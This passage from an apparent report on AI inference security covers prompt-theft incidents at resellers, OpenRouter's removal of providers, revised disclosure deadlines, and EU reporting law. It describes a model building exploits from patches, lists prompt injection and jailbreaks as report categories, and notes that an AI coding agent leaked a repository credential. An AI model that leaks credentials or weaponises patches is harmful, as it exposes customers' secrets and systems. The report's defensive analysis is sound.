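- 24 November: MiniMax gives its explanation. Reuters reports that Moore has identified it as the unnamed lab.

The two events on 11 November suggest that warnings had reached some companies at least eight days before publication, though the shared date could be a coincidence. Thieves were still using planted keys and links in mid-November, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. The providers may have stopped leaking by then, because a thief can use a copied key long after the provider has repaired its servers.

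Dragos withheld the providers' names but published clues for victims, including two labels that the attacker's AI tool sometimes attached to its requests. Other AWS customers could search for these labels in their own logs. Finding neither label does not rule out an attack, because only a small fraction of the traffic carried labels identifying the attacker's tools.

Private notice made sense for the break-ins, since the providers were victims too and could shut the attackers out. It made little sense to give advance notice to resellers who were reading their customers' prompts, so the ones to warn were the marketplace, any routers that used it, and the customers.

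### OpenRouter cuts off three providers

OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's version of one model). It did this partly as a precaution, so losing the status is not evidence that an endpoint leaked. Endpoints must pass a check to get the status back. OpenRouter also notified customers who might have been affected, and told some that people may have read prompts sent to MiniMax directly or through three resellers.

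OpenRouter said Dragos's tests revealed no breach of OpenRouter's systems. The pattern of thefts supports this. A thief inside the router would probably have used secrets sent to many providers, but Dragos tied the break-ins to only three.

Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three removed or breached providers, or said whether they were the same companies. News reports disagree about which ones OpenRouter removed:

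- ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* lists Together AI, Phala and Novita, and says that a fourth company, Atlas Cloud, withdrew its models voluntarily. IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* gives the same three names. Both rely on BleepingComputer, so they count as one source.
- Miller writes that the three were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala, and cites a post on X.
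- Network Security Magazine says that Together AI, Phala and Novita had published notices about leaks, but does not connect those notices with the removals.

Only Phala is on both lists, and the end of its OpenRouter traffic is consistent with removal. The public evidence is not enough to identify the other two. Dragos found three breached hosts, OpenRouter removed three providers and mentioned three MiniMax resellers in its email, and three companies published notices, so these groups could easily be confused.

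### Can others repeat the test?

OpenRouter is permanently adopting Dragos's method to check whether providers leak prompts or forward them elsewhere. It is well placed to do this because it knows which provider received each request and can mix planted secrets with ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest provider cannot easily recognise them. But it also earns money from routing requests to these providers, so its results would be more convincing if it published them for each provider by name.

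A company that buys inference can run a smaller version of Dragos's test by putting fake keys in prompts to its own provider and setting an alarm that goes off if anyone uses them. This complements SemiAnalysis's audit tool, which finds outdated software on a rented machine but cannot detect whether anyone is reading prompts. The test also avoids the question of permission, because the company sends prompts without trying to enter the provider's systems.

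The test may work less well now that attackers know about it. A thief who logs in to an empty AWS account may guess that the key was bait and avoid similar ones. Testers will probably have to keep changing what their secrets look like.

### Three notices, three kinds of leak

By 23 November, Together AI, Phala and Novita had disclosed leaks. In *Security event* (2026), Together AI told customers about an incident involving some of the prompts they sent in June and July. ENTER.CO summarises what each company said.

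| Company | What went wrong | Requests affected | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential for a code repository, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts | Some requests to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 | June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that handled live requests | DeepSeek V4 Flash requests from OpenRouter | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
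| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests to MiniMax's own service | Some requests to MiniMax models | 28 May to 11 November |

Together AI could have prevented its leak by not storing the samples. The company was frank about the embarrassing cause, but its notice came more than three months after customers had sent the last of the prompts. Buying directly from Together AI would not have kept a prompt out of its stored samples, which complicates Moore's advice to deal directly with a leading provider.

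Phala sells inference in trusted execution environments, the protected hardware that NEAR AI also uses. The hardware should have kept the attacker out, but Miller said the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker also had to get in through Phala's monitoring dashboard. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which Phala's real traffic passed through software left in developer mode.

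Phala's notice is probably the most useful of the three. In it, Phala names the model and the dates, and admits that the attacker may have stayed more than two weeks beyond the confirmed period. The company also published a detailed technical report. The dates in the notice overlap with the thefts Dragos saw in late October, but that does not prove they were the same incident.

Novita did not report a break-in, but its mistake sent prompts to MiniMax, even when a customer had chosen Novita to prevent that. MiniMax was also storing links from some of the prompts it received. Novita gave exact dates for the mistake, which lasted 167 days, and these help customers work out what to replace.

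Atlas Cloud had a similar problem without a routing mistake. It deliberately sent requests to MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to avoid having customers' data processed in China. It later stopped and told customers who had used three named MiniMax models to treat any secrets in their prompts as exposed, which is about all a customer needs to know to act.

### Should customers have heard sooner?

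A customer who learns of a leak can replace the keys and passwords that were in their prompts and check their accounts for intruders. They do not need to know how the attacker got in, so an early warning could leave that out, and the attacker would learn from it only that somebody had noticed.

This could still do some harm. An attacker who knows about an investigation may delete evidence or find another way in. If the provider has not yet shut the attacker out, customers may send their new keys through the compromised server. Dragos also risked accusing the wrong company, because hundreds of its routes contained a system it could not identify.

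These are good reasons to wait for days, perhaps a week or two, but not for months. Whether Dragos waited too long depends on when it first saw somebody use a stolen secret. If that was in July, customers went four months without a warning they could have acted on. If the thieves who stole secrets in July didn't use them until October, the delay was much shorter.

Thieves tried keys within hours, too soon for any warning to stop them. A later warning would still have helped, because on 1 November an attacker was checking whether keys stolen earlier still worked. Anyone who had replaced their keys by then would have denied that attacker access.

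In October Akamai, an internet security company, summed up its disclosure advice as "protect first, publish second", meaning that companies should warn their customers privately before publishing a blog post, according to the 30 October edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). OpenRouter could warn its customers by email because it knew where it had sent each request. But its emails could not reach people who bought directly from the same providers, and an app's users would hear only if the developer passed the warning on. NEAR AI published an account of its own break-in within days, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026).

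Withholding the provider's name is therefore harder to justify here than in SemiAnalysis's tests, where providers had repaired the faults, or said they had, and nobody had found a theft. Dragos could have told the provider and the router as soon as it confirmed a theft, and given them seven days to remove the attacker and warn customers. Google Project Zero set the same limit for flaws already under attack. Dragos could then have published the provider's name, the affected models and the dates, without explaining how the attacker got in.

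Customers who don't know which providers leaked have to assume that any of them could have. Network Security Magazine advised anyone who had sent secrets through third-party AI hosts since July to replace all of those secrets. A large company could end up changing thousands of keys that were never stolen. The advice would also miss some exposed keys, because Together AI's leak included prompts from June and Novita's began in May.

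## Shorter deadlines: the 2026 rules of Project Zero and Anthropic

In November 2026, Google Project Zero and Anthropic, two prominent finders of software flaws, shortened the time they give vendors before publishing a flaw. Project Zero announced its change on the 13th. Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search open-source code for flaws, followed on the 16th. Both argued that AI has made secrecy less useful.

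### What changed

Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to patch a flaw. If it met that deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch. A vendor that was about to miss the deadline could ask for up to 14 more days.

Project Zero calls its new policy "Full X", where X is the number of days from report to publication. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, X is currently 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The publication date no longer depends on whether a patch exists.

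Part of the reason is workload. Help Net Security reports that Project Zero often negotiated with vendors over whether a flaw counted as fixed, especially in code that the vendor does not ship to users. Much of a hosted inference service is such code. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and says it cannot keep negotiating over each one. It will still tell the public whether a fix exists.

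Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the 90-day deadline to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for all others, starting with flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. If a maintainer does not reply, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Anthropic will release full technical details 30 days after a patch is out, instead of 45. It keeps its seven-day limit for flaws already under attack.

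Reports still open on 1 January keep their old deadline. A serious flaw reported on 31 December is therefore due to become public by 31 March, but one reported on 1 January is due by 31 January.

Anthropic has also been holding back reports of serious flaws that are past the old 90-day deadline. It is giving the maintainers 30 more days before it puts the reports on its public dashboard. It does not say how many of these reports there are. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. It had probably reported some of the rest only recently, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling the company.

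The two organisations disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Project Zero argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it, so it gives every flaw the same deadline. This seems only partly right, since attackers presumably look hardest for the flaws that would benefit them most. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of severity. A weakness of this approach is that a maintainer can gain 15 days by rating a flaw as moderate.

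### One flaw under seven rules

Suppose a finder reports a flaw on day 0 and the vendor releases a patch on day 50.

| Rule | Details become public | Compared with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 90+30 (old) | Day 80 | 30 days after |
| Project Zero, Full 90 (now) | Day 90 | 40 days after |
| Project Zero, Full 60 (February 2027) | Day 60 | 10 days after |
| Project Zero, Full 30 (January 2028) | Day 30 | 20 days before |
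| Anthropic, old | Day 50; full technical details on day 95 | Same day; 45 days after |
| Anthropic, new, high or critical | Day 30; full technical details on day 80 | 20 days before; 30 days after |
| Anthropic, new, other flaws | Day 45; full technical details on day 80 | 5 days before; 30 days after |

Anthropic promises to share details at the deadline or when a patch comes out, whichever is first, but also to withhold full technical details for a while after the patch. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, called these two statements contradictory in the earlier version of the policy, and the new version keeps both. The dates in the table are based on the assumption that Anthropic first publishes enough for defenders to act on, and the rest later. The policy does not make clear how much Anthropic would publish on day 30 if there were still no patch. A maintainer who is making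 progress can ask for 14 more days, which in this example would move the deadline from day 30 to day 44.

Project Zero's current rule is later than its old one here, by ten days. If the vendor patches on day *p*, within the 90-day limit, the old rule gives day *p* + 30 and the new one gives day *X*. The new date is later whenever

*p* < *X* − 30.

Compared with the old rule, Full 90 delays publication for any flaw patched before day 60, and Full 60 for any flaw patched before day 30. If developers fixed a flaw in an inference engine in ten days, it would have become public on day 40 under the old rule. Under Full 90, it stays private until day 90 unless the vendor asks for earlier publication or somebody else publishes the details. This rewards vendors for patching early, but defenders wait longer for information that could help them recognise attacks.

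Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 fixed flaws from 2026 by early November. Vendors fixed 19 of them within 30 days, 36 within 60 and 54 within 90. If vendors worked at the same speed, Full 90 would delay publication for 33 of the 57, while Full 30 would publish 38 before a patch existed. The true share published before a patch would be higher, because the 57 leave out flaws that vendors had not yet fixed, including six past their deadline.

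None of the listed flaws was in an inference engine. The most relevant were five in the Linux kernel, which containers share, and developers fixed all five within 31 days. Open-source developers may therefore find it easier than phone makers do to write a patch within a 30-day limit, though installing it on every server takes longer.

### The argument for publishing sooner

Project Zero and Anthropic make roughly the same argument:

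1. AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find a flaw while it is still secret.
2. AI also lets attackers turn a patch into a working exploit almost at once.
3. Secrecy therefore protects users less than it used to, both before and after the patch.
4. Vendors can fix flaws faster, partly because AI can help write the patches.
5. Finders should therefore give vendors less time.

The evidence on rediscovery is suggestive but thin. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no rate. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, but that could partly reflect a larger number of reports overall. A better example is a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* says that on 11 August 2026, OpenAI and the security company Calif independently reported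 the same underlying mistake, which had been in the code for decades.

A lot depends on how often this happens. If there is a chance *h* each day that somebody else finds a flaw, the chance that it stays secret for *t* days is

(1 − *h*)ᵗ.

If *h* is 0.1% per day, a flaw has a 91% chance of staying secret for 90 days, and the old deadline looks fine. If *h* is 2% per day, the chance falls to 16% for 90 days but is still 55% for 30 days. Neither organisation has published an estimate of *h*.

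The evidence on patches is stronger. In June 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview 18 security patches for the Firefox browser. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* (2026) reports that the model built working exploits for eight of them. It built the first within an hour of the patch appearing in Firefox's public code, 18 days before the release that would deliver that patch to users. The model also worked on 21 Windows flaws without the source code. It crashed the system with 18 of them within six hours, and turned eight into full takeovers for about $2,000 each.

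Ten of the Firefox patches did not yield an exploit, so Project Zero is right to call instant exploitation an imperfect model of what attackers do. But someone attacked a decoy LMDeploy server half a day after the main advisory, which suggests that operators have very little time.

If attackers can work out flaws from patches this quickly, withholding the details after a patch achieves little. Project Zero concluded this and dropped its 30-day wait. Anthropic kept a waiting period, which is odd. A wait is usually meant to keep exploits from unskilled attackers, but Anthropic's own researchers concluded that somebody "with no specialized expertise" can now make one from a patch.

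The case for publishing before a patch exists is weaker. Even if *h* is 2%, there is only a 45% chance that somebody else has found the flaw by day 30, but publication reveals it to every attacker at once. In the example above, users would then be exposed for 20 days, until the patch arrived. Early publication helps them only if they can protect themselves in the meantime, for example by switching off a feature, or if the deadline makes the vendor finish the patch sooner.

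Deadlines seem to speed vendors up. Google Project Zero compared reports about one vendor's product over seven years and found that the vendor's responses had become 40% faster. But a vendor that now needs 77 days would have to become 61% faster to meet a 30-day limit.

### What a deadline cannot speed up

A rushed patch can do damage of its own. According to Hackaday, Reuters reported that experts and US officials blame rushed patches for a recent string of outages at airlines, banks and workplaces. The link is hard to prove in individual cases. For example, a faulty fix took down Microsoft 365 in November, but it had been running since July. Hurried patches can also fix only part of a flaw, as Nvidia's first Container Toolkit patch did after 24 days of work.

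Many inference providers put off patches because installing them can cause an immediate, visible outage, while a break-in may never happen. The Hacker News' *N-day is Becoming N-Hour. Patching Faster Won't Save You* (2026) cites Verizon figures showing that organisations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using, up from 32 the year before, and fully patched only 26% of those flaws. A shorter deadline for vendors does not reduce the time operators take to install a patch.

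For volunteers and small teams, the problem is too many reports for too few people. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. While working on the August reports, they also had to handle more than 100 others that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers under this sort of pressure will "burn out and give up".

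Anthropic responds by including a suggested patch where it can and agreeing on a pace before sending a project many reports. This should help, but only with Anthropic's own reports, and somebody still has to check the patches. A project may get 20 more reports from other finders in the same month, each with its own deadline. Vendors told Project Zero that they might fix the flaws it reported before worse ones reported by others.

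Fixes for hardware and large clouds take longer, for reasons that extra staff would not remove. Project Zero gave the makers of the chips affected by Meltdown and Spectre 216 days, and says it may still make exceptions for hardware. Anthropic will negotiate a timetable for software that is hard to deploy and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. GPUThor has no software patch, so a deadline could only determine when operators learned that they needed to change their settings.

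Neither policy deals clearly with a GPU cloud that has the patch but needs weeks to restart thousands of machines. Anthropic can wait longer when a patch is unusually complex to deploy. Project Zero will not move its date, but it wants vendors to plan temporary protections, such as disabling the faulty code. That request is probably more useful for a cloud provider, because the provider can often change a setting on every machine faster than it can replace the software.

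### Two leaks in two months

The PHP flaws became known as PHP2Shell. When PHP ran out of memory while building a piece of data, its clean-up code could treat the half-built data as valid, which could let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. A second flaw left old data behind for the next request.

PHP's developers planned to release fixes on 22 October 2026. The times below are in UTC, and most come from Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), which summarises the PHP Foundation's account.

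- 20 October, about 15:00: the flaws' CVE numbers spread on forums and social media.
- 19:30: PHP announced that it would release the fixes a day early.
- About 20:00: Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies spread.
- 21 October, 07:41: Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made container images, published images containing the fix.
- 14:00: PHP released the fixes.

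One of the people who posted the CVE numbers was a self-employed consultant with no connection to the companies involved. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that the consultant wanted to alert other PHP users and had been told there was no embargo by a contact, who had heard it from somebody else. Traffic Light Protocol labels are meant to prevent this, but they are easily lost when people paraphrase a message.

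Chainguard had received the patch early so that it could publish at the same time as everyone else. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended publishing first, saying he had consulted several researchers and released the fix to the public as well as to customers. Attackers already knew that something was wrong, but for more than six hours they could study the fix while most PHP users had no way to install it. If Chainguard thought waiting was too dangerous, it could have pressed PHP to bring the release forward for everybody.

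Akamai responded to the affair with *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*. It accepted that leaks happen and objected mainly to people with inside knowledge who then raced to be first to confirm the flaws, reproduce them or publish. Akamai approved of a company that confirmed the leak but withheld the technical details, and criticised a researcher who published a proof of concept before the patch.

Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* made a related complaint that an unnamed competitor had switched on protection across its whole network before the agreed date. Anyone could then work out the flaw by sending test requests and seeing which ones the network blocked. Xen's rule on early patching would forbid a change that reveals a flaw this way. Fastly is probably right on this point, though it has a commercial reason to criticise a faster rival.

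The damage was smaller than people feared. Cybernews' *PHP’s nightmare is far from over* reports that Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks within 45 minutes of the release and millions by the next day. Three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, because the exploit was hard to use on real websites. The panic also led London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services to take their websites offline.

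On 17 November Calif said that details of another of its findings, Java4Shell, had also leaked and that it was publishing early. The flaw was in Java, a language that many large companies use for their servers. On some newer processors, a malformed message could make Java write past the end of the memory set aside for it. Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes the same afternoon, so the fixes were evidently almost ready before the leak. Operators who could not update could turn off the faulty feature. Calif described the flaw but held back its exploits for particular applications.

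These leaks support part of the argument for shorter deadlines. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers spread, so an attacker may have found the flaws independently or heard about them privately. Both become more likely the longer a flaw is kept secret.

But 30 days would not have been enough to fix PHP2Shell. PHP's developers had noticed signs of the problem in 2024 but failed to agree on a fix. After the reports of 11 August they made it their top priority, and still needed 71 days to release one. Under a strict 30-day rule, the details would have been published on 10 September, while most of the world's websites were unprotected. The public leak came in the last two days, after the developers had shared the patch with distributors. Giving distributors less notice, or telling fewer of them, might have prevented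 the leak without rushing the developers.

### The weaknesses that nobody will name

Less than three weeks after shortening its deadlines, Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach to another set of findings. On 5 December 2026, it and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not reveal the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and gave no date for publishing any of this.

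The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The US National Security Agency (NSA), however, warned of a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Both companies urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards based on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

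Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack put any system in use at risk, so withholding them would not have protected anyone.

The premise about rediscovery applies to the December findings at least as much as to ordinary flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are rivals, found weaknesses separately, and they warn that other countries' labs could do the same. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked the companies to suspend this research. They replied in a statement that slowing down would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If they are right, the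 December findings will not stay secret indefinitely either.

The premise about patches does not apply, because replacing one cryptographic standard with another reveals nothing about what was wrong with the first. The replacement standards were already public, so operators can start moving to them without learning the details. Secrecy therefore harms defenders less than it would with a flaw in vLLM.

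The premise that vendors can work faster also mostly fails. No single company can fix the mathematics, so a 30-day deadline would not put pressure on anyone. Browsers, banks, cloud providers and the makers of many devices have to change, and some of those devices will probably never receive an update. Publishing a working method before they have made those changes could expose far more people than publishing one software flaw.

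Withholding the methods therefore seems justified, but whether to withhold the names of the algorithms is harder to judge. An inference provider that uses several kinds of encryption would benefit from knowing which to replace first, but a rival lab might learn from the names alone which algorithms to attack with its own models. As with Whisper Leak, an eavesdropper may already have stored traffic, and users cannot tell whether their old messages are at risk.

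The weakest part of the arrangement is that it sets no date. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American networks, so it has some reason to prefer a long silence. People outside the US have no say in how long that silence lasts. The companies could have promised to review the decision in mid-2027, when they expect their own systems to be safe, and to name the algorithms then unless they could explain publicly why not. That would have told attackers nothing useful and given everyone else a date to work towards.

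## Whether AI companies accept reports, and what the law requires

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a company only if someone there reads the report. In 2025, researchers at the University of Edinburgh examined what AI companies promise people who find flaws, and Wiz found out how often AI companies reply to reports.

### What 264 companies promise

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers 264 companies from AI product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. The researchers looked for each company's disclosure policy on bug bounty platforms (websites that handle rewards for reported flaws), in the standard file where websites list security contacts, and through search engines. They found 168 policies or contact addresses.

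The team sorted the text under 15 headings, such as which products researchers may test and how soon the company promises to reply. In the policies of the 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws, they also labelled 422 passages by theme. Two of them labelled the same 100 passages separately and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of passages they labelled alike and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. They scored 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They then put the companies into three groups:

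- Proactive: 46 companies (17%) explain how they treat AI flaws. Nine, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage reports. Another 29, including Amazon and Nvidia, cover AI in their ordinary policies. Eight, including OpenAI, direct AI reports to a separate channel that pays no reward.
- Silent: 115 companies (44%) accept reports but do not mention AI flaws.
- Restrictive: 103 companies (39%) refuse AI reports or have no reporting channel.

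"Restrictive" is a misleading name for the last group, because 96 of its 103 companies have no channel that the team could find for reporting any flaw, which looks more like neglect than a decision to turn researchers away. The other seven refuse reports about AI. The 96 could fix much of this by publishing an email address. Only 8% of companies that provide models had no channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms.

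When a policy doesn't mention AI, the omission matters less for inference infrastructure than for the models themselves. If one customer can read another's data, that is a security flaw under almost any policy. The policies that did mention AI made roughly this distinction between infrastructure and models.

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
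| Getting around permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Using up computing resources | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hiding instructions in text the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, but the companies' reasons help explain the pattern. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI says problems with a model's behaviour often cannot be fixed directly. Neither reason applies to an inference engine flaw that harms other customers and can be patched by developers.

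Some flaws in serving systems look like flaws in the model. When GRIEF's test request made a model answer 63 instead of 87, the victim would have seen only a wrong answer. A company that doesn't accept reports of hallucinations might close such a report without checking the serving engine. A finder should therefore start by showing that another customer's request changed the answer.

A company's policy does not always predict how it will respond to a report. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched AI flaws that its policy does not mention. Of the providers told about Whisper Leak, some fixed it, some declined to, and some never replied.

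### Half of Wiz's notices got nowhere

Wiz searched GitHub for passwords and access keys that companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading AI firms, had published by mistake. SecurityWeek reports that 65% of the companies with a presence on GitHub had leaked at least one. One leaked token gave access to about a thousand private models, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*.

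Wiz tried to notify every affected company, but in about half the cases the message did not get through or nobody replied. ElevenLabs and LangChain were among those that responded quickly.

At most about 32 companies had leaks, so the exact share means little. But these were prominent firms, and a leaked key is one of the easiest security problems to fix, because the company can cancel and replace it. Some may have done this without replying, though Wiz says that others failed to resolve the problem. A finder who gets no answer can also contact the service that issued the key, which may be able to cancel it.

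### Flaws that leave no public record

A cloud provider can fix flaws in its own servers without telling anyone because its customers have nothing to install, and an announcement may bring only bad publicity. An inference provider with fewer published flaws is therefore not necessarily safer than one with more.

The CVE catalogue used to leave most of these flaws out. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, criticised an old rule limiting CVEs to products that customers controlled or could install. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, forbid organisations that assign CVEs from refusing to assign one solely because the flaw is in a cloud service or an AI system. If every affected product is a hosted service, the record must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service".

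Flaws in hosted services can still go unrecorded. The rules recommend, but do not require, publishing a flaw and assigning it a CVE if it could cause significant harm or if anyone besides the supplier has to act or assess the risk. They also forbid assigning a CVE to a flaw that nobody expects to make public, so a provider can usually avoid a record by not disclosing the flaw.

A finder who publishes a flaw can get a CVE assigned to it without the provider's cooperation. If the organisation with the first right to assign the CVE refuses, or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether the flaw is real. If it is, that body must have someone else assign the CVE within another 72 hours.

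The three largest cloud companies have set their own thresholds for issuing CVEs. Microsoft said in June 2024 that it would issue them for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. Google Cloud made a similar promise that November. In 2025, AWS's policy was to issue a CVE for a flaw with a severity score of at least 4.0 if customers had to act or assess the risk, or if the flaw was likely to become public. Microsoft's and Google's promises are better for customers when a critical flaw has been fixed centrally, but they do not cover the less serious flaws that AWS's lower threshold might include.

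A CVE record can identify the affected service by date instead of version number. An inference provider's customers could then work out which prompts were at risk, as Novita's customers could from its notice.

The rules also help determine whether an unsafe default setting is a flaw in the software or a mistake by the operator, a question raised by the attack on NEAR AI. Default settings that allow direct exploitation should normally count as vulnerabilities. SGLang's control route, which could run code and had no password by default, seems to qualify. But the rules allow an exception for defaults that are widely known and consistently documented, and vLLM's developers could argue that this covers the insecure internal connections described in their security guide.

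### Europe's reporting duty

The Cyber Resilience Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), does make some reports compulsory. It sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of them apply from December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives three steps:

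1. An early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation.
2. A full notification within 72 hours.
3. A final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available.

Manufacturers follow the same first two steps for severe security incidents, then file a final report within a month. They file everything through one website, which normally sends it to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act also requires them to inform affected users.

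A researcher's report alone does not trigger the duty. The legal definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. A provider would probably never have such evidence for an attack that leaves no trace, such as Whisper Leak.

Hosted services mostly fall outside the Act. According to the Commission's July 2026 guidance, as summarised in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software that runs remotely for users is usually a service, not a product. The main exception is remote processing that a product needs in order to work and that its manufacturer develops or commissions. The law firm Heuking (2026) reads the guidance the same way.

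| Who | Must they report exploited flaws under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Chip maker that sells graphics cards in the EU | Yes |
| Maker of an AI app that users install | Yes, including flaws in a server it developed if the app depends on it |
| Company that sells software containing an open-source engine | Yes, for its own product |
| Volunteers who maintain a free engine | No |
| Foundation or company that supports a free engine | Only as far as it takes part in development, and apparently not yet |
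| Inference provider or GPU cloud that customers use online | Usually not |

The foundations and companies in the fifth row are open-source stewards under the Act. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes their limited duty. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page says they will use the reporting website "once applicable", which suggests that the duty has not started.

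The attack on NEAR AI came two months after manufacturers' duty to report began, but the Act may not have required NEAR AI or SGLang's developers to report it, because NEAR AI sells a hosted service and SGLang is free. A company that sells a product containing SGLang might have had to report the exploited flaw, but only once it learned of the flaw.

A separate EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires cloud computing providers of medium size or larger to report significant incidents. A large GPU cloud would have to report a serious break-in, but not a flaw it repaired before anyone used it. Data protection law may also require a report if personal data in prompts leaks. A small inference provider could fall outside both the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 even if it handles very sensitive prompts.

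The reporting duty covers older hardware than the Act's other rules do. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, it includes products sold before the Act applied and continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. If criminals began using GPUThor, Nvidia would probably have to report it even for old cards it could not repair.

The 24-hour reporting limit may be hard to enforce. When the reporting website opened, it did not record when a manufacturer learned that a flaw was being exploited, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Manufacturers have to prove that date from their own records.

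Reporting also increases the number of people who know about a flaw that may have no patch. The national team that first receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is available, but can delay this in exceptional cases, under conditions set out in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026). Attackers already know about these flaws, so the extra risk is smaller than for a flaw still under embargo, but a leak could give one group's method to others.

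The July guidance is not binding and changed none of the duties. A proposed EU law, the Digital Omnibus, would create a single entry point for incident reports that companies now file under several laws, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Member states were still negotiating the proposal in June (Council of the European Union, 2026). The single entry point would reduce companies' paperwork but would not by itself bring hosted inference under the Cyber Resilience Act.

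### Protection for researchers

A researcher who tests a system without permission may be breaking the law even if they report everything they find. In the United States, the main risk is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under that law for good-faith security research. To qualify, the testing must be designed to avoid harm, and the results must be used mainly to make that kind of system, or its users, safer.

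The Justice Department's policy guides federal prosecutors but does not change the law. It does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing, and the department can withdraw it.

Companies can add their own protection through a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. A company can waive only its own rights, so an inference provider's safe harbour cannot waive those of its customers or of the GPU cloud whose machines it rents.

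Tests that reach other customers' data, as one SemiAnalysis test did, are the riskiest. A researcher who sees another customer's data by accident should stop testing, record only enough to prove the flaw, and tell the provider.

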